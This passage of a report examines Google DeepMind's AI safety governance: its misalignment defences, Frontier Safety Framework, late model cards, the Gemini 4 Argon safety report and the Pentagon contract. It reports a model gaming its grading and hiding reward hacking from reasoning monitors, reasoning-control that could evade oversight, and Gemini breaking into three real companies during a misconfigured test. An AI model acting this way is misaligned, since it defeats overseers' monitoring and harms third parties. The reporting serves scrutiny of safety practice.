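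Google DeepMind (2025) set out the thinking behind this work in a long paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety & Security*. The paper covers four kinds of risk:

- **Misuse:** a person uses AI to do harm, for example to attack a power grid.
- **Misalignment:** the AI itself does something harmful that its developers didn't intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm by accident, without knowing that it will.
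- **Structural risks:** many people and AI systems interact badly, though no single one of them is at fault.

Most of the paper is about the first two, where a developer's technical work can help most.

The researchers propose two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the model to have the right goals. This gets harder as models improve, because people train a model partly by grading its answers, and they can't reliably grade work they don't understand. One possible solution is to have two copies of the model debate in front of a human judge. If each copy points out flaws in the other's answer, the judge may be able to spot a bad answer even if they couldn't produce a good one.

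The second line of defence is meant to work even if the training has failed. Developers limit what the model can access, monitor its actions and block suspicious ones, much as a bank guards against a dishonest employee. These controls are close to the opposite of the freedom for digital minds that Page reportedly recommended in Napa.

The interpretability researchers have since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, as they explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They now prefer problems where they can measure whether a method helps, such as detecting that a model is hiding something.

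Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety work, is fairly optimistic. In a December 2025 interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin, he doubted that AI will become catastrophically misaligned by default. He expects researchers to see problems coming because they can already practise supervising and interpreting today's models. He also thinks people read too much into some alarming experiments. In one by Anthropic, a model tried to keep its values when its developers wanted to change them, but Shah points out that its training had arguably taught it to do that.

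Wiblin objected that good behaviour in current models is weak evidence about systems far more capable than people. Shah partly agrees, because a model might behave differently once it was powerful enough to take over, and nobody can safely test this beforehand. Like Page, Shah is optimistic, but his optimism depends on people continuing to do safety research.

### Researchers who left

Google's best-known dispute with its own researchers was about ethics rather than extinction risk. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and the biases learned from their training text. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. In December 2020 she set conditions for complying and said she would agree on a leaving date if Google didn't meet them.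 Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and didn't meet the company's bar for publication. Thousands of employees and outside academics protested. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who had used a script to search her own email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential files out of the company.

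Page and Brin had given up their executive posts a year before Gebru left, and nobody has tied them to either dismissal. The research was commercially awkward for Google because language models were becoming central to its search engine. The episode is still relevant to safety because a company that can dismiss researchers for criticising its products on ethical grounds can also dismiss those who warn that a model might be dangerous.

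People who left later had differing views of Google's conduct. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, but he said Google had acted very responsibly. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems, moved to Anthropic in March 2025. He wrote that he didn't think DeepMind's leaders supported the kind of high-impact security and privacy research he wanted to do. Alex Turner resigned in June 2026 over the Pentagon deal.

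These are a few people from a very large company, and researchers often move between AI labs. Carlini's complaint is the most worrying of the three for the safety of Google's models, because he described a lack of support for finding their weaknesses.

### What a headcount leaves out

The size of a safety team is a poor measure of what it can do, because testing an idea on a large model takes a lot of computing power. Forty people with 5% of Google's AI chips could probably achieve more than four hundred who had to wait weeks for each experiment. Google hasn't published how much computing power its safety researchers get.

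The safety staff's authority matters at least as much as its size. Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder, leads an AGI Safety Council that works with the unit's broader review council. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the AGI council's purpose as safeguarding the company's "processes, systems and research" against extreme risks, which could mean anything from giving advice to blocking a launch. Legg is well placed to be heard and called AI his number one risk for the century as early as 2011, but like Hassabis, he is relying on influence.

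The safety researchers help write Google's main rules for dangerous models, so a few dozen people can affect what thousands of others build. Their influence depends on how strict those rules are.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

The current rules are in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026. Google released the first version in May 2024. The framework covers severe risks from Google's most capable models. It is built around "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if Google took no precautions.

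| Area | What a model must be able to do, in short | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help people with modest resources enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | 2+ |
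| Speeding up AI research | Has already made AI progress much faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Automating AI research | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels describe how well Google should protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without Google's safeguards. The levels come from a scale by RAND, a research institute. It runs from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which should stop the most capable governments. Google added level 2+, which has extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals.

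Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for significant but not severe harm. A model reaches one of these levels when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight so well that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google must then periodically assess the danger, including from its own employees' use of the model.

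If Google trains a new model that is unusually good at hacking, several things should happen under the framework before the public can use it.

1. Google tests the model's abilities, giving it tools and plenty of computing time so that the results don't understate what it can do.
2. It compares the results with an alert threshold, which it sets somewhat below the critical level because the next model might jump past that level between tests.
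3. If the model has crossed the alert threshold, Google investigates how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan.
4. If the model has reached the critical level, Google adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring accounts for misuse.
5. Google attacks the safeguards to see whether they hold, then writes a safety case, meaning a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
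6. The "appropriate governance function" reads the safety case and decides whether the release can go ahead.

Google doesn't say who belongs to that last body. The framework's governance section is one short paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no committee or executive. Pichai may have the last word, as he does on most things at Google, but the framework doesn't specify who does. It gives no one outside the company a vote. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new thresholds and tighter security but calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgment.

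Under the framework, Google writes the rules, runs the tests, judges the results and decides whether to release the model. The 3-3-3 board would have included outsiders in these decisions.

### How strict are the rules?

The framework commits Google to a procedure. If a model reached a critical level and Google released it without a safety case, the company would be breaking its own published rules. The framework leaves Google much more room to judge what counts as acceptable.

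The most troubling allowance is that, when Google assesses the remaining risk of misuse, it may consider whether a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards is already public. If one is, releasing Gemini would add little danger, since a terrorist who can get help from one chatbot gains little from a second. This reasoning is sensible for each company alone, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

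Google can also fall short of the recommended security level if it judges its protection adequate, for example because it matches what others do for similar models. For a model that could automate AI research, Google recommends security level 4 but stresses that the whole industry must adopt it. A rule that depends on rivals' behaviour is a weak restraint on a company racing them, though Google has a point that securing one dangerous model achieves little if thieves can steal an equally dangerous one elsewhere.

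The rules also restrict releases much more than development. Google can keep training a model that has passed a critical level if it considers the weights secure enough. It doesn't have to show that its safeguards work until it wants to release the model or put it to a high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research. Google can also skip the full assessment for small private releases to trusted testers if the unnamed governance body accepts the risk.

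Google can rewrite the framework whenever it likes. It has published four versions in two years and expects the document to "evolve substantially". The changes aren't suspicious in themselves, since the tests and threats are changing too. The latest version is stricter in some ways. Google announced it in a section added to Google DeepMind (2025), a blog post from the previous September, where readers could easily miss it.

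Google's safety framework now has some legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Such a fine would be trivial for Alphabet, though a public finding that Google had ignored its own safety rules would be embarrassing. The bigger limitation is that Google wrote the framework. As long as the framework lets the company decide what risk is acceptable, Google is unlikely to violate it unless it is quite careless.

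### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's worst lapse in keeping its public promises came on 25 March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. In a model card, a developer reports how it tested a model and what risks it found. Within a week, Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use.

Google had agreed with the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it promised to disclose models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. When Fortune (2025) asked about the missing model card two weeks after the release, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that the documents were "forthcoming". Google also called the release experimental, but that was a poor excuse for the missing card once the whole public had access.

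Google published a short model card in mid-April and expanded it later. In May, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) still said that the detailed technical report would come only after the 2.5 models became generally available. That report, published in June, showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. It hadn't reached the critical level, so the framework didn't forbid the release. But the model was already in wide use before outsiders could check this.

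In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, which the campaign group PauseAI UK had organised. They accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and said the release "sets a dangerous precedent". Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the British government's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

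This reply didn't answer the complaint very well. The lawmakers were asking why the public had to wait for the results, and careful private testing would not have excused the delay. In Google's defence, late paperwork harms nobody if the model is safe, but most people have no other evidence that it is.

Google probably delayed the document because it was in a hurry to compete, and nobody has reported another reason. The document didn't hold up the release, so even someone impatient for digital successors would have gained almost nothing by postponing it.

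Google's later documentation is much better. In November 2025, Google published a separate report on the framework's tests for Gemini 3 Pro. In it, Google described how it imagined a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and conceded that its estimates of the resulting harm were highly uncertain.

### What Google reported about Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages in autumn 2026. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a selected group of cybersecurity experts got it first, without the usual restrictions on hacking, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before criminals found them. The model found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced general availability in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October, about two weeks later.

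This time Google released the safety information with the model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and includes results from outside testers and a long section on loss of control. Google also looked for signs that Argon could tell when it was being tested and deliberately did badly. A model that hides its abilities this way could stay below every threshold in the framework.

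Google concludes in the report that AI has automated some parts of AI research but has not yet significantly accelerated it from end to end. If Google had found otherwise, the model might have reached the critical level for speeding up research and triggered stricter rules. The framework lets Google base this judgment partly on its own experience of how fast its research is going. Google knows more about this than anyone else, but outsiders have no good way to check.

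Anca Dragan, one of the leaders of Google DeepMind's safety work, and a colleague summarised the results on the day of the general release in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). They reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

They also disclosed a training error involving the model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of trouble, especially reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. For example, a program that has to pass a set of tests might detect them and print the expected answers.

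In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the notes as well as to the work. The model could then avoid some of the penalty by writing about its shortcuts less. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the notes, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run.

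The last two results are worse when combined. If the model cheated 1,000 times at first, 112 of them silently, and cheating then rose by 26%, it would later have cheated 1,260 times, about 459 of them silently. Silent cheating would have roughly quadrupled, but anyone who searched the notes for talk of cheating would have thought the model was improving.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the notes. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the silence. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

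The result also matters for the framework, which cites monitoring a model's reasoning as an example of a safeguard against losing human control. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. Nobody knew this at its release because the relevant test didn't exist yet. A model with that skill could in principle weaken the safeguard further by keeping its real plans out of its written reasoning.

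Google deserves credit for publishing the error, because doing so made the company look clumsy and rivals can avoid the same mistake. However, the disclosure did Google little harm, since the affected run never became a product.

### Gemini breaks into three companies

Google was less forthcoming about an accident that affected other people. In May 2026 Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models for developers, gave Gemini a hacking exercise. In such exercises, a model normally tries to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. But Irregular had misconfigured the test, which let Gemini reach the open internet, and Gemini broke into the servers of three real companies.

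Gemini reportedly took no information from the companies it hacked. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes the accident to human error. The setup was clearly at fault, but Gemini's behaviour was also part of the problem. A human security tester who noticed that a target belonged to a stranger would be expected to stop, and the second line of defence in Google DeepMind's paper is meant for cases where a model doesn't stop.

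The public learned of the break-ins in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them and Google confirmed the report. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar accidents. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google was one of the few labs that hadn't disclosed any. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) complains that Google kept quiet for months.

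Google may have had decent reasons to wait, such as giving the three companies time to repair their systems, but it is harder to see why it needed to wait until a newspaper called. The framework didn't oblige Google to tell the public either. In it, Google says only that it aims to inform governments when a model that has reached a critical level poses a serious, unresolved risk.

The accident exposes a gap in rules built around releases, because testing the model was enough to harm someone, even without public use. Poorly isolated tests become more dangerous as models get better at hacking, and the framework's capability tests require such exercises.

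### Outside grades

The best-known outside comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A panel of AI academics and governance experts reads each company's public documents and any survey answers it sends. The panel then grades the company from 0 to 4, where 4 is an A, in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, current harms and existential safety (preparation for dangers that could end humanity).

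| Edition | Google DeepMind's grade | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | C- | 1.76 | 3rd of 7 |
| December 2025 | C | – | 3rd of 8 |
| July 2026 | C | 2.01 | 3rd of 9 |

The first row comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the second from Fortune (2025) and the third from eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic led the latest edition with 2.66, and OpenAI scored 2.28.

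Google ranks respectably in the index despite a poor grade. In December 2025 every company got a D or an F for existential safety. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the reviewers found it "jarring" that companies were pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely. The institute wants much stronger regulation of AI, so it has an interest in showing that voluntary measures fail. The reviewers set the grades, but the index isn't entirely independent of the other evidence in this report, because Tegmark is also the main witness to Page's remarks in Napa.

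Google's slightly higher score may not mean the company has become safer. The panel relies heavily on what companies publish, so better documents can raise a grade even if the models are just as risky. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the same edition found leading companies weakening key commitments.

### Is this what indifference would look like?

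Some of Google's conduct suggests that the people running its AI work care whether humanity survives. In 2023 Hassabis and Legg signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though Pichai, Page and Brin did not. Hassabis and Legg's researchers spend years on problems such as stopping a model from deceiving its supervisors, and Google's release rules include a threshold for loss of human control.

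Profit explains part of this, and a reputation for safety research also helps attract scientists. But an executive who didn't care about human extinction would have less reason to approve safety research on machines far more capable than today's, so the safety teams are modest evidence that someone at Google does care.

The safety teams and the framework are also modest evidence that Google doesn't hold the kind of successionism that would accept any digital successor, though they aren't evidence against the kind that wants only good ones. Neither founder is reported to have shaped them, so they are better evidence of what Hassabis, Legg and their colleagues think than of what Page thinks.

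The discretion in the rules, the late card and the silence about the break-ins suggest that Google wants to be safe but also wants to keep up with its rivals and avoid embarrassment. There is no public example of Google holding back a profitable model for a long time because its safety staff objected, which would be a more revealing test. The nearest example is Argon's two weeks of restricted access, from which Google lost very little.

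## Why did Google drop its weapons pledge, and what followed?

Google had won some of the work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones, partly to help choose targets. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in 2018 and several resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but withdrew the promise less than seven years later. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

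### Project Maven and the 2018 pledge

Google at first defended Maven on commercial grounds, arguing that Amazon and Microsoft were already competing for such work, according to a May 2018 *New York Times* report cited by Fortune (2018). The *Times* had also obtained an email in which Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist for AI in Google's cloud business, worried that the media might decide Google was secretly building AI weapons.

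Brin made a broader case, telling employees that month that it would be better for the world if militaries worked with Google and not only with traditional defence contractors. Fortune's columnist called this a rationalisation that could justify almost any risky decision, which seems a bit harsh. A company with staff and customers worldwide may well be more reluctant to support abuses than one that sells mainly to its own country's army. But Brin's argument works only if the company keeps some say over how the military uses its technology.

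The *Times* reported that Brin also said he had discussed the matter extensively with Pichai and Page, who was still chief executive of Alphabet. This seems to be the only report connecting Page with Google's military work, and it doesn't include his opinion.

Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June 2018, about a week after Google said it wouldn't renew the Maven contract. The principles, which Google called "concrete standards", listed applications the company would not pursue. Two of these made up the weapons pledge: weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

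Google's weapons pledge still allowed some military work. *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*, a news story from the day of the announcement, notes that Pichai planned to continue military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

The weapons clause was also ambiguous. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage doesn't injure anyone, but it may directly help someone decide what to bomb. A general-purpose model such as Gemini is even harder to classify, because an army could use it to hurt people even though that is clearly not its principal purpose.

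Even so, the pledge had some effect. Later in 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. (It also lacked some of the government certifications that the contract required.)

### What changed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the 2018 text with a shorter one, *AI Principles*, built around bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. The table compares the two.

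| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI whose main purpose or use is to injure people | No equivalent |
| Surveillance | No AI for surveillance that violates international norms | No equivalent |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Use human oversight and due diligence to align with those principles, user goals and social responsibility |
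| Overall harm | No technology likely to cause overall harm; where there is a material risk, proceed only if benefits substantially outweigh it, with safety constraints | Develop and deploy AI where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
| Human control | Appropriate human direction and control | Appropriate human oversight |
| Bias | A separate principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias | Testing, monitoring and safeguards to avoid unfair bias |
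| Privacy | Notice, consent and control over the use of data | Promote privacy and security, and respect intellectual property |

Most of the 2018 objectives survive in some form, but the list of forbidden applications is gone. Under the 2025 rules, Google can build a weapon if it thinks the weapon would do more good than harm, which the 2018 rules prohibited. The remaining reference to international law doesn't replace that ban, because many weapons are legal.

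Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, gave the reasons in the company's blog post *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that international bodies had since published their own guidelines. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI. They thought democracies should win it, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should therefore work together on AI that "supports national security".

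Google didn't mention in its post that it was removing the weapons pledge. When the news agency AFP asked about the removal, a Google spokesperson pointed to the same post, Fortune (2025) reported. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter to Google that the closest the post came to acknowledging the change was a vague commitment to pursue AI responsibly. AFP also noted that the change came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

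Hassabis said more in an interview ten days later, Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google had a duty to help where it was uniquely able to. He also argued that large language models had become a commodity, with Chinese, Western and open-source versions available to almost anyone. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention, but said that some countries were building them.

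In April 2025 Time asked Demis Hassabis whether he had compromised on the ban on military use that he obtained when he sold DeepMind to Google. He denied it and said, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. He also gave a commercial reason, that working with governments helps Google work with other regulated industries, such as banking and health care.

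The 2018 principles already contained a test of benefits against risks, as Hassabis says. They also contained prohibitions that applied whatever the result of that test, and he and Manyika removed those prohibitions. Turner points out that Hassabis announced the changes himself.

His examples don't explain the removal either. He told both interviewers that Google could help defend against cyberattacks and biological threats, but the 2018 principles explicitly allowed military cybersecurity work and didn't rule out biological defence. Google needed to drop the pledge only if it wanted to be free to do work the pledge might have forbidden.

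The commodity argument is better. If an army can download a decent model for free, Google prevents little harm by refusing to sell it one. But the argument is weaker for selling the military Google's best model, which nobody can download.

### What Google agreed with the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Google signed on 27 April, more than ten weeks before the deadline.

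Neither side has published the contract. The terms come from The Information, which cited one person familiar with the matter. Reuters said in a story in The Jerusalem Post that it could not initially verify the report, but *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) later cited a source who confirmed the agreement. Google's public-sector unit called the agreement an amendment to an existing contract.

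The agreement reportedly includes a sentence on the two uses that worried critics most, stating that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. It also leaves open who decides what oversight is appropriate, and it doesn't cover surveillance of people outside the United States.

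Google reportedly has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions about operations. It also agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, interprets this as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He considers Google's terms looser than OpenAI's, but cautions that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract.

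To see how these terms could work together, suppose a military intelligence agency buys phone-location records from a data broker and asks Gemini to identify everyone who regularly attends protests. Legal experts say the government can lawfully buy such data and analyse it with AI, even on a scale that amounts to mass surveillance. Gemini's filters might stop the request at first. The agency could then ask Google to change the filters, and Google would have no contractual right to block the project.

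Autonomous weapons are a less immediate concern. A Google DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan said that today's large language models are too slow and too big to run inside a drone. He worried more that the Pentagon might expect the same terms for later, much more capable systems.

Turner also warns that Gemini itself might misbehave on a military network. Google's Frontier Safety Framework treats reading a model's written reasoning as one safeguard against losing control of it. Classified networks are normally cut off from commercial ones, so Google's staff probably couldn't read that reasoning, and the military may not have people trained to do it. An AI that deceived its users would then have access to powerful people and infrastructure under weak oversight. The Pentagon could train its own monitors, but nobody has reported whether the contract requires this.

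### Google's defence

Google said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies that support national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It also said it remained committed to the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, defended the Pentagon contract after staff protested. In a memo to staff, Google said it "proudly" works with the US military.

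The point about other companies is accurate, since OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted similar language. Google was following its industry, and a refusal by Google alone might not have changed what the military could do. The stated commitment on surveillance and weapons is less reassuring, because Google gave up the contractual power to enforce it.

Managers also told staff that the Pentagon would get only API access, meaning it could send requests to Gemini and receive answers. Turner thinks this is misleading. A company that runs an API on its own servers can usually check the requests for misuse, but the military would hardly send Google classified battle plans in readable form. He guesses that Google places servers inside the military's secure network, where Google can't see the requests.

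Google did turn down some weapons work that year. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg reported the withdrawal on the day Google signed the classified deal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

The two decisions fit a distinction in Hassabis and Manyika's 2025 post between custom work and widely available general-purpose technology. A drone-swarm controller is obviously a military product, and Google's reviewers could judge it as one. With Gemini, they would have to weigh the benefits and risks of uses that the Pentagon is free to keep secret. Turner welcomed the withdrawal but argued that the classified deal prevents such warnings from reaching ethics-minded executives.

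### Why the staff had less power than in 2018

On the morning of 27 April, more than 560 employees published an open letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* says news of the agreement came out hours later. Soon more than 600 had signed the letter, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and a researcher told Nolan in early May that the total had reached about 1,000.

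Unlike with Maven, Google didn't back down. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position. She said Google had learned from 2018 and shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that staff had used to organise. The anonymous researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one.

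The government's behaviour had also changed. In 2018 Google could leave Maven and lose little besides the contract. By April 2026 it had seen the Pentagon order contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Turner had warned managers in a memo that Google was likely to give in, partly because it had many government contracts and was exposed to antitrust cases.

At least two people resigned over the deal. Turner left on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, said that "management has lost its moral compass" and planned to leave in August after working out his notice. Turner knew of no others.

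### Turner's attempt to stop the deal

Turner has given the most detailed account of what happened inside Google DeepMind, though it is one participant's version and he is openly angry at several of the people in it. He first campaigned against Google's sale of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, after the department's officers killed at least two people in January. He turned to the Pentagon deal when the government began pressing AI companies for unrestricted use.

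Turner doubted that Google would care much if a hundred research engineers threatened to quit, but he thought it might care about losing a few people who were very hard to replace. Even a small group could weaken, though, if Google offered large bonuses to some members and the rest lost confidence. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project.

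Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis, Legg and DeepMind itself had also signed it. Turner reasoned that if Google gave the military unrestricted use of Gemini, the pledge would require Dean to leave, and that Pichai might refuse the deal rather than lose him.

In late February Turner collected about 250 signatures from Google DeepMind and Google Research staff on a petition asking Dean to resist. An organiser of a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon then encouraged him to approach Dean about the brief, and Dean signed it. The Google signatures probably had some effect, since the *New York Times* reported in March that they had added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company, which had already withdrawn from Maven.

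Turner also wanted to give Dean something specific to ask for, so he used his holiday time to write a 25-page proposal with contract language and a system for reviewing deals. He got comments on it from experts in military and surveillance law. The proposed terms would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence.

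Under Turner's plan, a seven-member review body would have advised Dean and Pichai on contracts. The chief scientist would have chosen its members, with two seats for Google's cloud business. To make the plan easier to accept, Turner limited delays to ten days and kept deliberations confidential. Executives could have overruled the body, but Google would have had to report these decisions to its AI staff each year. Anyone who wanted to dissolve the body would have had to give notice and disclose any unresolved violations.

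This body is much more modest than the one DeepMind's founders sought. All its members would have worked for Google, and it couldn't have blocked a contract. But the disclosure rules dealt with a weakness of the 2014 safety board, which disappeared without anyone having to explain why.

Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that he lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner won't say what else they discussed. On 1 April he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner offered to fly to London to answer questions and got no reply.

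Throughout March, senior managers had told him not to worry because Google's leaders would never sign such a deal. He learned from a chat group at 11.45 pm that they had signed.

People outside Google also disappointed Turner. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, agreed at a conference in February to push his association for a statement supporting AI companies against government coercion. Turner says neither the statement nor a promised poll of members appeared.

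### Was the seat at the table worth anything?

Hassabis had given up on formal guarantees in favour of earning a say in Google's safety decisions. Turner argues that the Pentagon deal was the clearest test of that strategy and that it achieved nothing. The contract contains no binding concession to employees with ethical concerns, and Turner asks when Hassabis's influence would obtain one if it couldn't do so then.

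Turner also disputes Hassabis's reason for distrusting boards, that a board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis. He agrees that it might not, but argues that an executive faces the same pressure and also owns shares, has friends among his colleagues and sees himself as part of the company. A board with reporting rules at least leaves evidence when it fails. Andreas Kirsch, then still a research scientist at Google DeepMind, independently reached a similar conclusion about relying on trust.

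Neither Hassabis nor Dean appears to have answered Turner in public. Hassabis's closest thing to a reply is his 2025 comments, made before the deal, about threats to democracy and the need to work with governments. Turner responds that Google could work with governments without accepting every demand. It could, for example, sell cyber defence tools to the military and still insist on binding limits elsewhere.

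One objection to Turner's plan is that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. He accepts this but thinks Google could then have walked away, perhaps together with other companies. That might have worked, since the government would have found it harder to punish several of its main AI suppliers at once than to punish Anthropic alone. But it would have been a large gamble with other people's money and jobs, and xAI would still have supplied the military.

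Turner's judgement of Dean and Hassabis is less well supported. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, since he thinks such a threat would have led to some binding limits in the contract. But Dean could have made the threat without changing the contract, if Pichai feared the government more than losing Dean. Turner acknowledges that Dean did more in public than any other Google executive. Hassabis may have argued against the deal in private, and Turner knew of one unnamed senior person who worked hard to stop it.

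These possibilities do little to support the seat-at-the-table strategy. If Hassabis objected, he was overruled on an issue he had cared about since the sale of DeepMind. If he didn't, the strategy depended on a man whose views about military work had changed. He might still have more success on the dangers of AGI, where Google has more reason of its own to be careful.

Dean left Google in August, and Turner praised him for honouring his pledge. There is no public evidence that Dean left because of the Pentagon deal, and he gave a different reason.

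### The union drive in London

Some of Google DeepMind's London staff have tried to get a formal say through a union. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) says their campaign began largely with concern about the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza. Organisers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including work that would let armies automate killing.

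On 12 November 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, says the application followed meetings about voluntary recognition that had gone badly. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said Google had treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

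As of 1 December, Steinhorn expected a vote "soon". She puts the number of staff whom the union would represent at 1,200, while WIRED's figure was about 1,000. (A separate union, Prospect, has also gained access to recruit at Google's British offices under a new law, as Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, explains.)

A win would give the organisers less than they want. When a British union gains recognition through the committee, the law requires the employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not military contracts, so the union could negotiate over those only if Google agreed. Still, a union could organise a large group of researchers who are expensive to replace, and Google couldn't dissolve it as it dissolved its advisory council in 2019.

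### Who decided, and where was Page?

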